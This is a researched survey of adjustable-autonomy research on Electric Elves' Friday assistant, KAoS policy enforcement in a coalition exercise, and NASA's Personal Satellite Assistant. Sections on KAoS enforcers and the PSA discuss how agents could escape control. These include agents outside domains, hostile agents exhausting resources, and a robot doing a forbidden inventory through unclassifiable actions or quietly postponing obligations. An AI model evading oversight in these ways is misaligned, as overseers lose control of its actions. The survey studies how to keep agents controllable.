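Chalupsky and colleagues describe one table under which Friday consulted its user if they had not arrived five minutes before the meeting. Friday then waited at the starting time. If the user was still missing five minutes after that, it delayed the meeting by 15 minutes without further permission.

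### Hard rules from the users

Some users wanted to be sure that certain decisions would come to them, whatever the calculation recommended. They probably could not express this as probabilities and rewards, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for writing constraints. A user selected a set of states by their features and specified what was forbidden or required in them.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
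|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent must never reach this state | A meeting rescheduled to noon |
| Forbidden action | The agent must never take this action in this state | Anything except asking, when the user is in the office at meeting time |
| Required state | The agent must eventually reach this state | The other participants have had an answer |
| Required action | The agent must eventually reach this state and take this action in it | Asking the user before the meeting starts |

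Users of the system wrote constraints like the two forbidding examples. The two requiring examples are illustrations.

The algorithm put constraints ahead of utility, so a large benefit could not outweigh them as it could outweigh a penalty. It gave each state a value with three parts, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether the agent might break a prohibition from that state onward, N lists the requirements it is certain to meet, and U is the expected utility. The algorithm compared actions first by F, then by N, and by U only if F and N did not decide between them. It would therefore choose any permitted action, however inconvenient, over a delay that moved a meeting to noon.

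Prohibitions also spread backward through the table. If a user's constraints rule out every action in some state, the agent must avoid that state and any earlier action that could lead there, even with a small probability. Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the table has no chance of breaking a prohibition exactly when F shows that its starting state is safe. This guarantee no longer holds if something happens that the model gives zero probability.

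Unlike TIGER's permission requirements, these constraints can conflict, because a user can forbid an action that another constraint requires. In that case the prohibition takes priority, although the designers could reverse this order. The agent can use F and N to detect the conflict and notify the user.

A constraint that forces Friday to ask applies only in the states the user has described, so it doesn't guarantee that the user makes the decision. Suppose a user forbids every action except asking when a meeting is five minutes away. If the user doesn't reply, a few minutes later the meeting is in a different state, where the constraint doesn't apply and Friday may decide alone. To keep the final say, the user would have to forbid independent action in all the later states too, and then Friday could leave colleagues waiting indefinitely, as the first version did.

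To measure the effect of the constraints, the researchers pooled those of all users, which gave ten distinct ones, and added them one at a time to the table for meetings, which began with 2760 states in this test. Together, the ten constraints removed 1180 states and cut the average number of actions available in each remaining state from about 3.3 to 2.5. They also made the calculation 28% faster, and 53% faster on an enlarged version of the problem. Even with all ten, many strategies remained open, and no single user was able or willing to write them all, so most of Friday's behaviour still came from the calculation.

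### What the experiments found

Scerri and colleagues report that, after the redesign, the agents never repeated any of the four failures. Friday made one long delay instead of many short ones, and it asked before cancelling a meeting because a wrong cancellation would be so harmful. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Group members sent each other very few emails about late meetings. This is encouraging evidence from real work, but the users were members of the research group, including Tambe and Pynadath. The researchers also had no comparison group and did not measure how much time the agents saved.

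Some users disliked having their location posted on a web page. Others started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons about privacy and social norms, as well as adjustable autonomy, in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*. The AI Incident Database lists the project as an incident on those grounds, under the title *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*.

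To check whether the agents behaved as the theory predicted, the researchers calculated the expected utility of simple strategies in six situations and compared the results with the strategies in the tables. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting scored 41.9, acting at once 14.8 and waiting indefinitely −277. None of the strategies in the tables involved waiting indefinitely, and all of them ended with the agent able to decide. The match was otherwise close, but only if one ignores the delays that often came before the first question. In four of the six situations, Friday put a meeting off twice before it asked its user anything. Leaving out these delays is a substantial omission because colleagues would have noticed them.

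Another experiment tested whether longer strategies were useful outside this office. The researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with different abilities and response times, including an agent that could always answer instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the best strategy usually gave that party a short time to respond and then let the agent act. The longest strategies appeared when waiting did moderate harm.

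The researchers then varied the penalties in the table for meetings and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states first rose and then fell. When the penalty was small, Friday could act alone because a mistake did little harm. When it was very large, Friday could also act alone, because it was clearly better not to move the meeting. It needed help mainly when the choice was close. The number also rose and then fell as the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason. When that penalty was very large, Friday acted alone because a slow reply from its user would do too much harm, even though its own decision was poor.

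Friday consulted people more as the stakes rose, but only up to a point, after which higher stakes led it to consult them less.

### A calculated strategy compared with a written rule

A supervisor who reads "ask before abandoning a survey" knows when a truck should stop and ask, even if the rule has gaps, as in TIGER, but nobody can read a table of 2800 states that way. To find out whether Friday will cancel tomorrow's meeting, a user has to run the calculation or wait and see. The threshold for asking is also implicit in numbers the designers chose, such as how much a colleague's lost minute counts against a wrong guess. Small changes to the values used in Electric Elves made little difference to the table, but Scerri and colleagues found other ranges where a small change altered it dramatically.

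In return, the calculation let an agent distinguish a five-minute wait at a workstation from a two-day wait for a decision about a presentation, and gain time when neither waiting nor acting was attractive. A written policy could include a deadline and a fallback, but its author would have to foresee which combination suited each situation. Later, the mine-clearing system Kaa used expected utility to decide on changes to written policies.

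Whether an agent needs a full calculation or only a simple rule depends partly on how much situations vary, as the speaker auctions showed. Each agent bid on whether its user was able and willing to present, and an auctioneer agent decided when to close the bidding or left the choice to the team leader. Of seven auctions, the agent settled five, and people settled two because of exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor. The meetings and the pattern of bids were much the same each time, so the researchers realized that one strategy would be enough. They replaced the general program with three lines of code, readable by anyone, that gave people time to decide and then let the agent act. The short version did almost as well when they replayed three auctions, closing the bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full calculation.

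Meetings varied too much for that, but even for meetings the calculation treated each decision as if it were the only one. A user with six questions on their screen is less likely to answer any of them promptly. The calculation also ignored what other agents were about to do, so Friday might interrupt its user about a meeting that another agent was going to delay anyway. Scerri and colleagues left both problems to future work and expected them to make the calculation considerably more complex.

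## KAoS in a coalition exercise: writing, reconciling and enforcing policies

Unlike the agents in Electric Elves, which shared one design and tried to help each other, the agents in a military coalition come from members who develop their software separately and keep secrets from one another. Any of these agents may be faulty or hostile, so KAoS controls them from the outside. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003) aimed to govern programs whose developers had never planned for KAoS, whether or not those programs cooperated or even knew about the policies.

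Most of the group worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. They tried KAoS in the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), an international project that built software agents to mirror the structure and rules of a military coalition. In its scenario, the fictitious country of Arabello joins the coalition. One of the coalition's agents is looking for a hostile submarine, and Arabello's intelligence agent, Arabello Intel, can supply reports from an underwater sensor grid. Arabello's administrators want to share sightings of the submarine without revealing the position of their own ships. The rules they write, like all KAoS rules, govern the agent's actions, in this case sending messages, and not its goals.

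### The parts of a policy

Every KAoS policy belongs to one of four classes: positive authorization, negative authorization, positive obligation and negative obligation. Its terms come from an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations between them. KAoS first used the ontology language DAML and later its successor, OWL. In 2003 the core vocabulary had about 80 classes, covering people, agents, groups, places and actions, and each application added its own classes.

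Arabello headquarters starts with a broad ban, which Bradshaw and colleagues call P1.

| Part of the policy | Content of P1 |
|---|---|
| Class | Negative authorization |
| Controlled action class | Communication by a member of Arabello-HQ with anyone outside it |
| Priority | 1 |
| Time stamp | The time of the last update |
| Site of enforcement | The actor, meaning the sender's side |

A policy's controlled action class describes a set of possible actions by restricting their properties, such as who performs them, where a message is going and how the sender encrypts it. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) explain in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* that KAoS policies have no separate if-then conditions. The class includes all the circumstances, so a policy applies to an action exactly when the action belongs to the class.

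Where a policy is enforced matters because an administrator may not control the machine that receives an action. Access rules normally take effect at the resource they protect. Arabello, however, cannot reasonably rely on other countries' computers to reject messages containing its secrets, so it blocks those messages at the source. Ponder used refrain policies for this, but KAoS needs only an ordinary prohibition, which a component other than the agent can enforce.

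People were not supposed to read or write the DAML code, and P1 shows why. Bradshaw and colleagues introduce their code for P1 as a ban on unencrypted messages, but the class in the code covers all communication, which makes the policy a complete ban. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) contains a version of the same policy with the class of unencrypted communication instead. The difference is one term in about twenty lines of code, and Bradshaw and colleagues use the complete ban in their worked example.

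### Domains, the editor and the right to change policies

Arabello-HQ is a domain, a group that KAoS treats as a unit for writing policies. A domain can represent a permanent organization or a team that exists for one task. It can span several computers and contain other domains, and an agent can belong to more than one if policy allows. Administrators can define a group by listing its members or by a shared property, such as running on a particular machine. A policy for a domain also covers agents that join later, so nobody has to rewrite P1 when headquarters adds another agent.

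Administrators write policies in a graphical editor, the KAoS Policy Administration Tool (KPAT). The administrator first selects an actor, and KPAT lists the actions that this kind of actor can perform. When the administrator chooses an action, KPAT shows its properties and the valid values for each, then generates the code. According to Uszok and colleagues, the list contains only actions for which KAoS has an enforcement mechanism, so administrators can't put an unenforceable policy into effect.

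KAoS also has to control who may use the editor to change policies. Its vocabulary divides actions into ordinary actions, such as sending a message, and policy actions, such as approving or enforcing a policy. Most agents may perform only ordinary actions, while authorized people and parts of the infrastructure may be permitted, or even required, to perform policy actions. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) points out that KAoS therefore needs no special "metapolicy" mechanism for rules about rules. For instance, Arabello could use one authorization policy to let its own administrators approve changes to P1 and another to keep the rest of the coalition from doing so. Trusted programs can also change policies, as the later system Kaa did automatically.

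### How KAoS detects a conflict

P1 would keep Arabello Intel from helping with the submarine hunt, so Arabello's administrators add an exception with a higher priority. Three policies are now relevant:

- **P0, from the coalition:** any action is permitted unless a policy prohibits it.
- **P1, from Arabello headquarters:** members of Arabello-HQ may not send messages to anyone outside the domain.
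- **P4, from Arabello's administrators:** Arabello Intel may send messages to members of the coalition's domain if a semantic filter passes the content.

The semantic filter checks what a message is about. It passes reports on a particular class of enemy submarine and stops reports on other ships, including Arabello's own.

Unlike TIGER, KAoS lets administrators write an exception as a separate rule, but that rule can conflict with others. KAoS recognizes three types of conflict: an action is both permitted and forbidden, both required and exempt from the requirement, or both required and forbidden. Other combinations are compatible, such as a policy that forbids an action and one that waives the requirement to perform it.

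Policies of opposing types conflict only if their action classes overlap, and comparing names won't always reveal an overlap. Jung and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets actor A communicate with anyone in group B, and a new one that forbids A to communicate with B1, a member of B. To find such cases, KAoS uses subsumption, which is reasoning about whether one class includes another. A theorem prover from Stanford University uses the definitions to determine whether the two action classes share any members. The classes in P1 and P4 do, since Arabello Intel is a member of Arabello-HQ and the outsiders whom P1 covers include coalition members outside that domain.

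KAoS then has to determine which policy takes precedence. In 2003 and 2004 it ranked policies by numeric priority and update time, favoring larger numbers and more recent updates. A policy without a number could inherit one from the person who wrote it. If this didn't resolve the conflict, KAoS prompted the administrator, who could remove one of the policies, change a priority or have KAoS reduce the scope of one policy. An option to split a policy and give its parts different priorities was still in development.

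Numeric priorities are a crude way to settle policy conflicts between countries, because a policy with priority 10 overrides one with priority 5 no matter who wrote them. The developers planned to let precedence also depend on factors such as the relative authority of the policies' authors or a general rule that prohibitions take precedence.

Some combinations of policies are harmful even though the policies don't conflict in this sense. Jung and colleagues describe a domain where one policy forbids members to communicate with each other and another forbids them to communicate with outsiders. The two prohibitions are consistent, but together they prevent members from communicating with anyone. KAoS did not yet warn administrators about such cases.

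### Subtracting one policy from another

When P4 outranks P1, KAoS uses a procedure called harmonization, which changes the lower-ranking policy as little as possible. It removes from P1 only what P4 permits. If KAoS deleted P1 entirely, every agent at headquarters would be free to talk to outsiders.

Each policy covers a set of combinations: a certain sender, doing a certain thing, to a certain recipient, with certain content. Mathematically, this is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations that take one element from each of several sets. With n sets for each policy, let

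P1 = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

P4 = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

The part of P1 that remains after subtracting P4 is then the union of n pieces:

P1 \ P4 = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

Sₖ = (A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

Here ∩ gives what two sets share, and Aₖ \ Bₖ gives whatever is in Aₖ but not in Bₖ. Suppose P1 forbids a message and P4 does not permit it. If we check its sender, action, recipient and content against P4 in that order, at least one check must fail. If the kth check is the first to fail, the message belongs to Sₖ and to no other piece. The pieces therefore cover everything that should remain forbidden, without overlapping.

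For Arabello, the calculation has four sets and produces three new prohibitions.

| Policy | Sender | Action | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (forbids) | Any member of Arabello-HQ | Communication | Anyone outside Arabello-HQ | Any |
| P4 (permits) | Arabello Intel | Communication | Coalition members | Passes the filter |
| P1-H1 (forbids) | Any member **except Arabello Intel** | Communication | Anyone outside Arabello-HQ | Any |
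| P1-H3 (forbids) | Arabello Intel | Communication | Outsiders **who are not coalition members** | Any |
| P1-H4 (forbids) | Arabello Intel | Communication | Outsiders who are coalition members | **Fails the filter** |

There is no P1-H2 because both policies control the same action. Subtracting communication from communication leaves nothing, so KAoS discards that piece.

An example with invented numbers can check that P1-H1, P1-H3 and P1-H4 together still forbid everything P1 forbade, except what P4 permits. Suppose headquarters has five agents, there are ten possible recipients outside it, four of them in the coalition, and there are three types of message, only one of which passes the filter. P1 forbids 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 combinations of sender, recipient and message type. P4 permits 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 of them, which leaves 146. P1-H1 forbids 4 × 10 × 3 = 120, P1-H3 forbids 1 × 6 × 3 = 18 and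 P1-H4 forbids 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, for a total of 146.

The new policies inherit P1's priority and time stamp, and KAoS keeps a pointer to the original so that it can restore P1 later. If Arabello ever wants to stop sharing the submarine reports, KAoS has to restore P1. Deleting P4 alone would still let Arabello Intel send the reports, because none of the three new prohibitions covers them and P0 permits whatever no policy forbids.

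KPAT shows the administrator the result of harmonization, and the new policies take effect only after the administrator approves them. Harmonization later became less important because Bradshaw and colleagues had changed KAoS so that policies often didn't need it. In the 2004 account by Uszok and colleagues, KAoS looks up the highest-ranking authorization that applies to an action. This lets P4 outrank P1 for the submarine reports without changing P1.

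### From the directory to the agent

Once the administrator approves the change, it has to reach the agents. The directory service stores the policies along with the vocabulary and the membership of the domains. Each computing environment has a guard, which holds the policies in force there. The guard uses enforcers, which are programs that control particular actions on a particular platform. For the Arabello policies, the process has five steps:

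1. The directory service sends the new policies to the guards responsible for Arabello's agents.
2. Each guard checks whether it has an enforcer for communication. If it doesn't, it finds one in a registry and starts it.
3. The enforcer for Arabello Intel replaces P1 with P1-H3 and P1-H4 and adds P4. The enforcers for the other agents at headquarters replace P1 with P1-H1.
4. When Arabello Intel tries to send a message, its enforcer intercepts it and describes the action: who is sending what kind of message, to whom, and with what content.
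5. KAoS compares the description with the stored policies, and the enforcer lets the message through or blocks it.

If no policy applies to an action, whether it is permitted depends on the default modality, which administrators set for each domain. The developers called a domain a "democracy" if it permits whatever is not explicitly forbidden and a "tyranny" if it forbids whatever is not explicitly permitted. If an agent belongs to two domains with different defaults, the guard uses the default of the higher-priority domain.

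When the enforcer lacks some information, such as what kind of ship a report concerns, KAoS assumes that the missing value falls within any prohibition and outside any permission. In this example, P1-H4 applies to the report, P4 does not, and the report stays in Arabello.

KAoS usually performs the comparison locally, both for speed and so that enforcement continues if the connection to the directory fails. Uszok and colleagues acknowledge that the directory can't send policy changes to the enforcers while the connection is down. A disconnected guard therefore keeps applying the old policies, and a prohibition written in response to an emergency might not reach the agent that caused it.

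How easily an agent can escape control depends on where the enforcer is. The strongest mechanisms are part of the operating system or the virtual machine, the software layer on which a program runs, because they work on any program there, however it was written. Aroma, a virtual machine the group used, could also limit an agent's use of the processor, disk and network, so a hostile agent could not bring down a computer by using up its resources. Other enforcers are extensions of the platform through which agents find each other. On one such platform, the CoABS Grid, developers had to change a single reference in their code before their agents could join KAoS domains. Agents without this change stayed outside the domains and typically got very limited permission to deal with agents inside. KAoS therefore needed some cooperation from developers on this platform, and access to other agents was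 their incentive.

### Why obligations are harder to enforce

An enforcer can block a forbidden message before it is sent, but it can't prevent an agent from failing to act. If a policy requires an agent to report its status to its supervisor every five minutes, the enforcer can detect a failure only after five minutes pass without a report. An enforcer for such a policy therefore usually monitors for the report and, if none arrives, either tries to diagnose and fix the problem or penalizes the agent. For example, it could reduce the agent's permissions or publish the failure to a service that records agents' reputations.

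An enabler is an enforcer that helps the agent meet an obligation or meets it on the agent's behalf. In the same example, the enabler would query the agent's status every five minutes and send the report to the supervisor itself. This works even if the agent forgets or refuses, provided the enabler can obtain what the obligation requires. In principle, an enabler could also request a person's approval for an agent that should ask first.

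Uszok and colleagues wrote in 2003 that KAoS could represent obligations and resolve conflicts between them but could enforce only authorizations. Monitors and enablers were planned but had not yet been added. By 2004, a successor to the CoAX scenario included an obligation. In the scenario, a planning program has to arrange the rescue of an airman down in the Red Sea, using what several countries offer. One coalition policy requires someone to notify the coalition commander once the rescuers have recovered him. KAoS finds this obligation while checking the draft plan and adds the notification as a step.

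Another policy in the same scenario prohibits using helicopters from Gao, a coalition member, to transport injured airmen. An enforcer applies it by removing Gao's helicopters from the search results. Uszok and colleagues note that coalition members might not want Gao to find out about this. Involuntary policies work without the agent's knowledge, which is an advantage but also makes it possible to use them against a partner who cannot object.

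### Asking what the policies allow

Agents and people can also consult KAoS before any action takes place. Jung and colleagues list five kinds of query, which the table illustrates with invented questions about Arabello.

| Query | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test permission | Whether policy permits a described action | May Arabello Intel send this sonar report to the coalition's agent? |
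| Get obligations | What an action or event would oblige someone to do | If the agent receives the report, must it log it or forward it? |
| Learn options | Which actions are available, or what an incomplete request still lacks | Which credentials are missing? |
| Make compliant | Changes that would bring an action within the policies | Which recipients or passages should the sender remove? |
| Get consequences | What would follow from an action, and from what follows in turn | If Arabello Intel sends the report, what will others then have to do? |

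The last of these still had several variants under investigation in 2004. To answer a query about a specific action, KAoS first finds the action classes it belongs to and collects the policies that control those classes. It then sorts the policies by precedence to find the dominant authorization. If that authorization is positive, KAoS also gathers any obligations the action would trigger.

KAoS can give a less definite answer when an agent asks about a step in a plan before the details are settled. "Send a sonar report to a coalition member" describes a whole class of actions, some of which P4 permits and some of which P1-H4 forbids. KAoS can give a firm answer if one policy covers the whole class, but if the policy covers only part of it, KAoS can report only that the step might be permitted. The developers therefore had KAoS enforce policies again while agents carried out a plan.

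### How fast it was

Checking every message against logical definitions could easily have made KAoS too slow to use, so the developers timed it. The figures in the table come from a computer with a 1.2 GHz Pentium III processor and 640 MB of memory.

| Operation | Year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Committing a policy, resolving conflicts and harmonizing | 2003 | A fraction of a second |
| Entering a new policy into the theorem prover | 2003 | Typically about ten times as long |
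| Loading the core vocabulary at start-up | 2004 | Under 16 seconds |
| Adding a policy | 2004 | Usually under 340 milliseconds |
| Querying the theorem prover | 2004 | A few milliseconds |

In 2003 the developers did not fully understand why entering new policies took so long. A year later, improvements to the theorem prover had made some of its operations at least ten times faster. Uszok and colleagues also reported in 2004 that an enforcer received its answer in less than a millisecond on average. In a DARPA logistics program, they tested KAoS with more than a thousand agents and hundreds of policies on a dozen or more platforms. Policy changes there took a few seconds to reach all the agents.

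These timings show that KAoS could check individual actions without noticeably delaying agents, even on the hardware of the time. Bradshaw and colleagues present Arabello as a worked example and report no other results, so it remains open whether Arabello's administrators would have written the right policies.

### One rule in three policy languages

*Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* by Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) compares KAoS with Ponder and with Rei, a policy language based on logic programming. The paper expresses the same rule in all three: professors may send their students the final examination grade, in encrypted form, only after the institute's director has approved it.

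The rule requires an agent to ask a human first. KAoS expresses it as a positive authorization whose action class includes an approval property, with the director as the required approver. On its own, this authorization restricts a professor's agent only in a "tyranny", and it doesn't make the agent ask the director.

Tonti and colleagues' KAoS version is broader than the rule in English. It permits any approved, encrypted message from a professor to any student, whereas their Rei and Ponder versions cover only grades sent to the professor's own students. Limiting the KAoS version to grades would probably have needed only another property. Limiting it to the professor's own students is harder, because the permitted recipients depend on the sender. Uszok and colleagues explained in 2004 that the version of OWL they used could not express a link between two parts of an action, and that they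 were adding rules to KAoS to handle such links.

Tonti and colleagues see the ontology as the main strength of KAoS, because it lets administrators write policies at any level of detail and lets KAoS find conflicts between them. The drawback is that putting an abstract policy into effect requires an enforcer for each class of action on each platform, and writing one is seldom easy. Ponder's policies refer directly to operations in a program and are easier to implement. Rei had an engine for reasoning about policies but no means of enforcing them, so it offered little or no protection against a malicious agent.

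They also write that nobody can change a Ponder policy at run time, because a compiler turns it into Java code. This seems to conflict with the first example in Ponder's documentation, the policy about managing policies. Perhaps they mean that an administrator can't edit a compiled policy and has to replace it. Four of the six authors worked only at the institute that developed KAoS. Two outside reviewers, De Coi and Olmedilla (2008), call the comparison "rather an argument for ontology-based systems" in *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages*.

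### Policies and norms

Other researchers tried to regulate agents with norms, which are standards of behaviour like those of a human society. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast norms with policies. An authority can put a policy into force or withdraw it at any time, whereas designers either fix norms in advance or let each agent learn and adopt them through its own deliberation. An agent can also choose to reject a norm, but a policy binds it without its consent. Norms work through rewards and sanctions after the fact, while policies prevent harm wherever possible.

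Prohibitions in KAoS fit this description well, but its obligations do not. When a monitor detects a missing report and lowers the agent's reputation, it enforces the obligation much as a society enforces a norm. The distinction therefore depends less on whether a rule is a policy or a norm than on whether anything can intervene before the agent breaks it.

Bradshaw and colleagues consider the approach of Pynadath and Tambe, two of the Electric Elves researchers, a hybrid because it combines hard constraints with the agent's own calculation. They add that it assumes the agents are similar and have a motive to cooperate. In their introduction to a more recent seminar on the subject, Singh and van der Torre place policies between norms and technical mechanisms, and define a policy as something that guides an autonomous party's decisions. P1 can work without guiding Arabello Intel's decisions,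 because the enforcer blocks any forbidden message the agent decides to send.

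## A robot for the space station: what KAoS could adjust and what it could not see

The KAoS group also planned to use its policies on the Personal Satellite Assistant (PSA), a softball-sized flying robot that NASA's Ames Research Center was developing to monitor conditions inside spacecraft and help astronauts. The group's work on space robots led it to spell out what a person can adjust about an agent's autonomy. The resulting model consists entirely of actions and does not represent goals.

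### Simulated astronauts and a planned robot

Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues (2000) proposed designing the robot with the help of KAoS and Brahms, a NASA program that simulates how people work. Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues (2001) later extended the plan to the robot's operation.

Brahms was meant to capture what a list of official tasks leaves out. In *Human-Agent Teamwork and Adjustable Autonomy in Practice*, Sierhuis, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a simulated day on the International Space Station. The simulation includes the crew's schedule and procedures, as well as sleep, meals, reading after dinner and flying around the station to look for tools. It also includes the "job jar", a list of tasks that astronauts can work on whenever they have time. The crew of three was spending much more time on maintenance than NASA had planned, and the researchers wanted to find out which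 tedious jobs robots could take over.

A Brahms agent acts through rules called workframes. When the agent's beliefs match a workframe's preconditions, it carries out the activities listed there, such as moving or sending a message. Brahms began as a closed simulator, but its developers later enabled it to run the same agents in a working system. Connecting it to KAoS let those agents run on several computers, communicate with agents built on other platforms and come under KAoS policies.

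The most practical use of the connection was in Mobile Agents, a project on exploring Mars. Brahms agents ran in the habitat, on a robot, on two all-terrain vehicles and in two spacesuits. They helped a crew member in the habitat keep track of astronauts 5 to 10 kilometres away. KAoS carried messages between the agents and helped them recover when the wireless network failed. Sierhuis and colleagues write that KAoS policies could also limit what these agents did, but they give no example of a policy in force.

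The space station project had a simulation of the astronauts' day, but its policies for human-robot teamwork were still in development. Sierhuis and colleagues call their results "preliminary but encouraging" and report no run in which a policy stopped or redirected a robot. They also leave open how general teamwork policies would affect what Brahms agents did. The robot only reached ground tests. Dorais and Gawdiak describe a series of five prototypes in *The Personal Satellite Assistant*, but NASA never flew one in a demonstration. The PSA work therefore shows how the group thought about autonomy, but provides no evidence of how well the group's policies worked on a robot.

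### What the robot can do, may do and must do

Jung and colleagues distinguished two senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency concerns what an agent is able to do, and self-directedness concerns what it is free to do under the policies in force. A robot can have a lot of one and little of the other, so the group doubted that anyone could rank agents on a single scale of autonomy.

The model divides actions into overlapping sets:

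- **Potential actions** are all the actions in the system's vocabulary, for every agent and person it covers.
- **Possible actions** are the potential actions that someone could plausibly carry out in the current situation.
- **Performable actions** are the possible actions that a particular agent is capable of, alone or with help. Capability depends on the agent's knowledge and skills and on resources such as battery charge.
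- **Permitted actions** are those that the authorization policies allow the agent.
- **Available actions** are both possible and permitted.
- **Obligated actions** are those that the obligation policies require of the agent.

An agent can achieve an action only if the action is available and the agent is capable of it:

Available = Possible ∩ Permitted

Achievable = Available ∩ Performable

The table applies the model to a robot like the PSA on a hypothetical afternoon when the hatch to a docked cargo ship is closed.

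| Potential action | Possible? | Performable by the robot? | Permitted? | Available? | Obligated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the module and measure the air | Yes | Yes, alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Film an experiment | Yes | Yes, alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take inventory of the lockers | Yes | Yes, alone | No | No | No |
| Replace an air filter | Yes | Only with an astronaut | Yes | Yes | No |
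| Inspect the cargo ship | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The robot can patrol and film by itself, and it can replace the filter if an astronaut joins in. It isn't allowed to take inventory, although it is able to. It has permission to inspect the cargo ship but can't get in.

The distinction matters most for obligations. Suppose a supervisor orders the robot to inspect the cargo ship while the hatch is closed. The robot can't obey, but a check that only compares policies with each other would find nothing wrong, because the inspection is permitted. To notice the problem, whoever adjusts the policies has to compare the obligated actions with the achievable ones.

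Jung and colleagues also want to limit an agent's permissions to what it can probably achieve. In the example, the robot would lose permission to inspect the ship until someone opens the hatch. This seems unnecessary when an action is plainly impossible, but it makes sense when the robot might attempt the action and do it badly. The group also worries about restricting a capable agent so much that it never does all it could.

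### Four things to adjust

If an agent can achieve too little, the model has four remedies: giving it more permissions, reducing its obligations, making more actions possible or increasing its capabilities. Each can also be reversed to restrict the agent.

The KAoS developers give the example of a patrol robot that receives permission to take inventory as well. In the table, the third row's "No" under "Permitted" becomes "Yes". Inventory is then available, and because the robot can do it alone, it is also achievable. But the permission gives the robot no reason to take inventory. That reason must come from the robot's own program or from a policy that obliges it to.

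**Obligations.** A supervisor can require a patrol every hour or waive the patrols while the crew sleeps. Jung and colleagues point out that an obligation commits an agent's resources, leaving it less able to do other work. If the robot has to film a long experiment, it may not have enough charge left to patrol. Waiving one obligation can therefore make another action performable without any change in permissions.

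The developers also mention an obligation to get a human's explicit permission before acting. TIGER's permission requirements expressed the same rule, but the two systems differ in when the duty to ask arises. A class of actions triggers a KAoS obligation, so the duty to ask about an inventory could arise when an astronaut requests one or when the robot tries to start scanning. In TIGER it arose earlier, while the agent was still considering a plan. Like any duty to ask, the KAoS obligation needs a prohibition alongside it.

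Every such question interrupts an astronaut. Sierhuis and colleagues were experimenting with policies that compared the value of notifying a person, acting without interrupting them and doing nothing. If notifying the person was best, the software would choose how to do it based on their location, their current task and the urgency of the matter. This resembles the calculation in Electric Elves, but shared software outside the agent would perform it, so even a simple robot could benefit. A strict duty to ask would rule out acting without interrupting the astronaut, even if the calculation favoured it.

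Opening the hatch changes the surroundings, making it possible to inspect the cargo ship, but does not change the policies.

An astronaut who offers to help with the air filter gives the robot a capability it lacks on its own. A second robot or a fresh battery could add capabilities for other jobs.

A policy on the robot directly changes only its permissions and obligations. To change the other two by policy, the supervisor would have to oblige someone else to open the hatch or help the robot. Giving an agent more options also increases the computation it needs to choose among them. Jung and colleagues see this as a reason to forbid or require certain actions in advance.

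Sierhuis and colleagues listed more specific settings that they wanted policies to control:

- which tasks the agent may carry out, by type or complexity
- which of its functions it may control by itself
- when it may override manual control
- how long it may operate alone
- when it may, or must, interrupt a person for guidance

The first setting comes closest to authority over goals, because a supervisor could use it to keep the robot from doing inventories at all. But it would restrict only what the robot does, so the robot could consider or even plan an inventory without breaking the policy.

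### Why the developers chose actions

The KAoS developers said they referred to actions rather than goals because they assumed that the system adjusting an agent's autonomy could regulate only observable actions. An agent's goals are inside its program, which that system may be unable to access. The developers therefore defined a policy as a constraint on machine-executable actions.

Sierhuis and colleagues argued that teammates need to distinguish four kinds of goals: a member's goals for themselves, a member's goals for the team, the team's goals for a member and the team's goals as a whole. They wanted agents and people to harmonize these goals at every stage, from recognizing that they need help to disbanding the team. An agent would need to represent goals to do this, but the policies would still take effect when it acted.

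Suppose the robot on patrol has to report an air reading every 30 minutes. It reports at 14:02. At 14:05 an astronaut asks it to film an experiment, so it abandons the patrol goal and adopts the filming goal. An enforcer that intercepts the robot's actions has nothing to block, because the robot is allowed to fly down the module and switch on its camera. A component that monitors the obligation detects a problem only when no reading arrives at 14:32, 27 minutes after the robot changed its goal.

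The delay can be longer if the same actions serve both goals. A robot that flies slowly past the lockers with its camera on could be patrolling or starting an unauthorized inventory. The enforcer can apply the prohibition on inventories only if it can recognize one from what it intercepts, such as a request to read a locker's tag. If the robot records ordinary video and counts the lockers' contents later, the enforcer may never intercept an action it can classify as taking inventory.

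This limitation matters least for prohibitions on dangerous actions. A robot can adopt the goal of entering a forbidden area without doing harm if the enforcer stops it at the entrance. Abandoning a goal is harder to control because the robot may only have to do nothing. Postponing a goal can go completely unnoticed. If the robot finishes filming in time to take its reading at 14:30, it has met the obligation and no report records the interruption.

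A KAoS policy can therefore govern goal adoption only where adopting a goal is an action that passes through a guard. If the robot had to sign a task out of an electronic job jar before starting it, for example, a policy could forbid it to sign without approval. Administrators could easily add a term for this action to the KAoS vocabulary, but it would be hard to make sure that the robot never started a task without signing for it.

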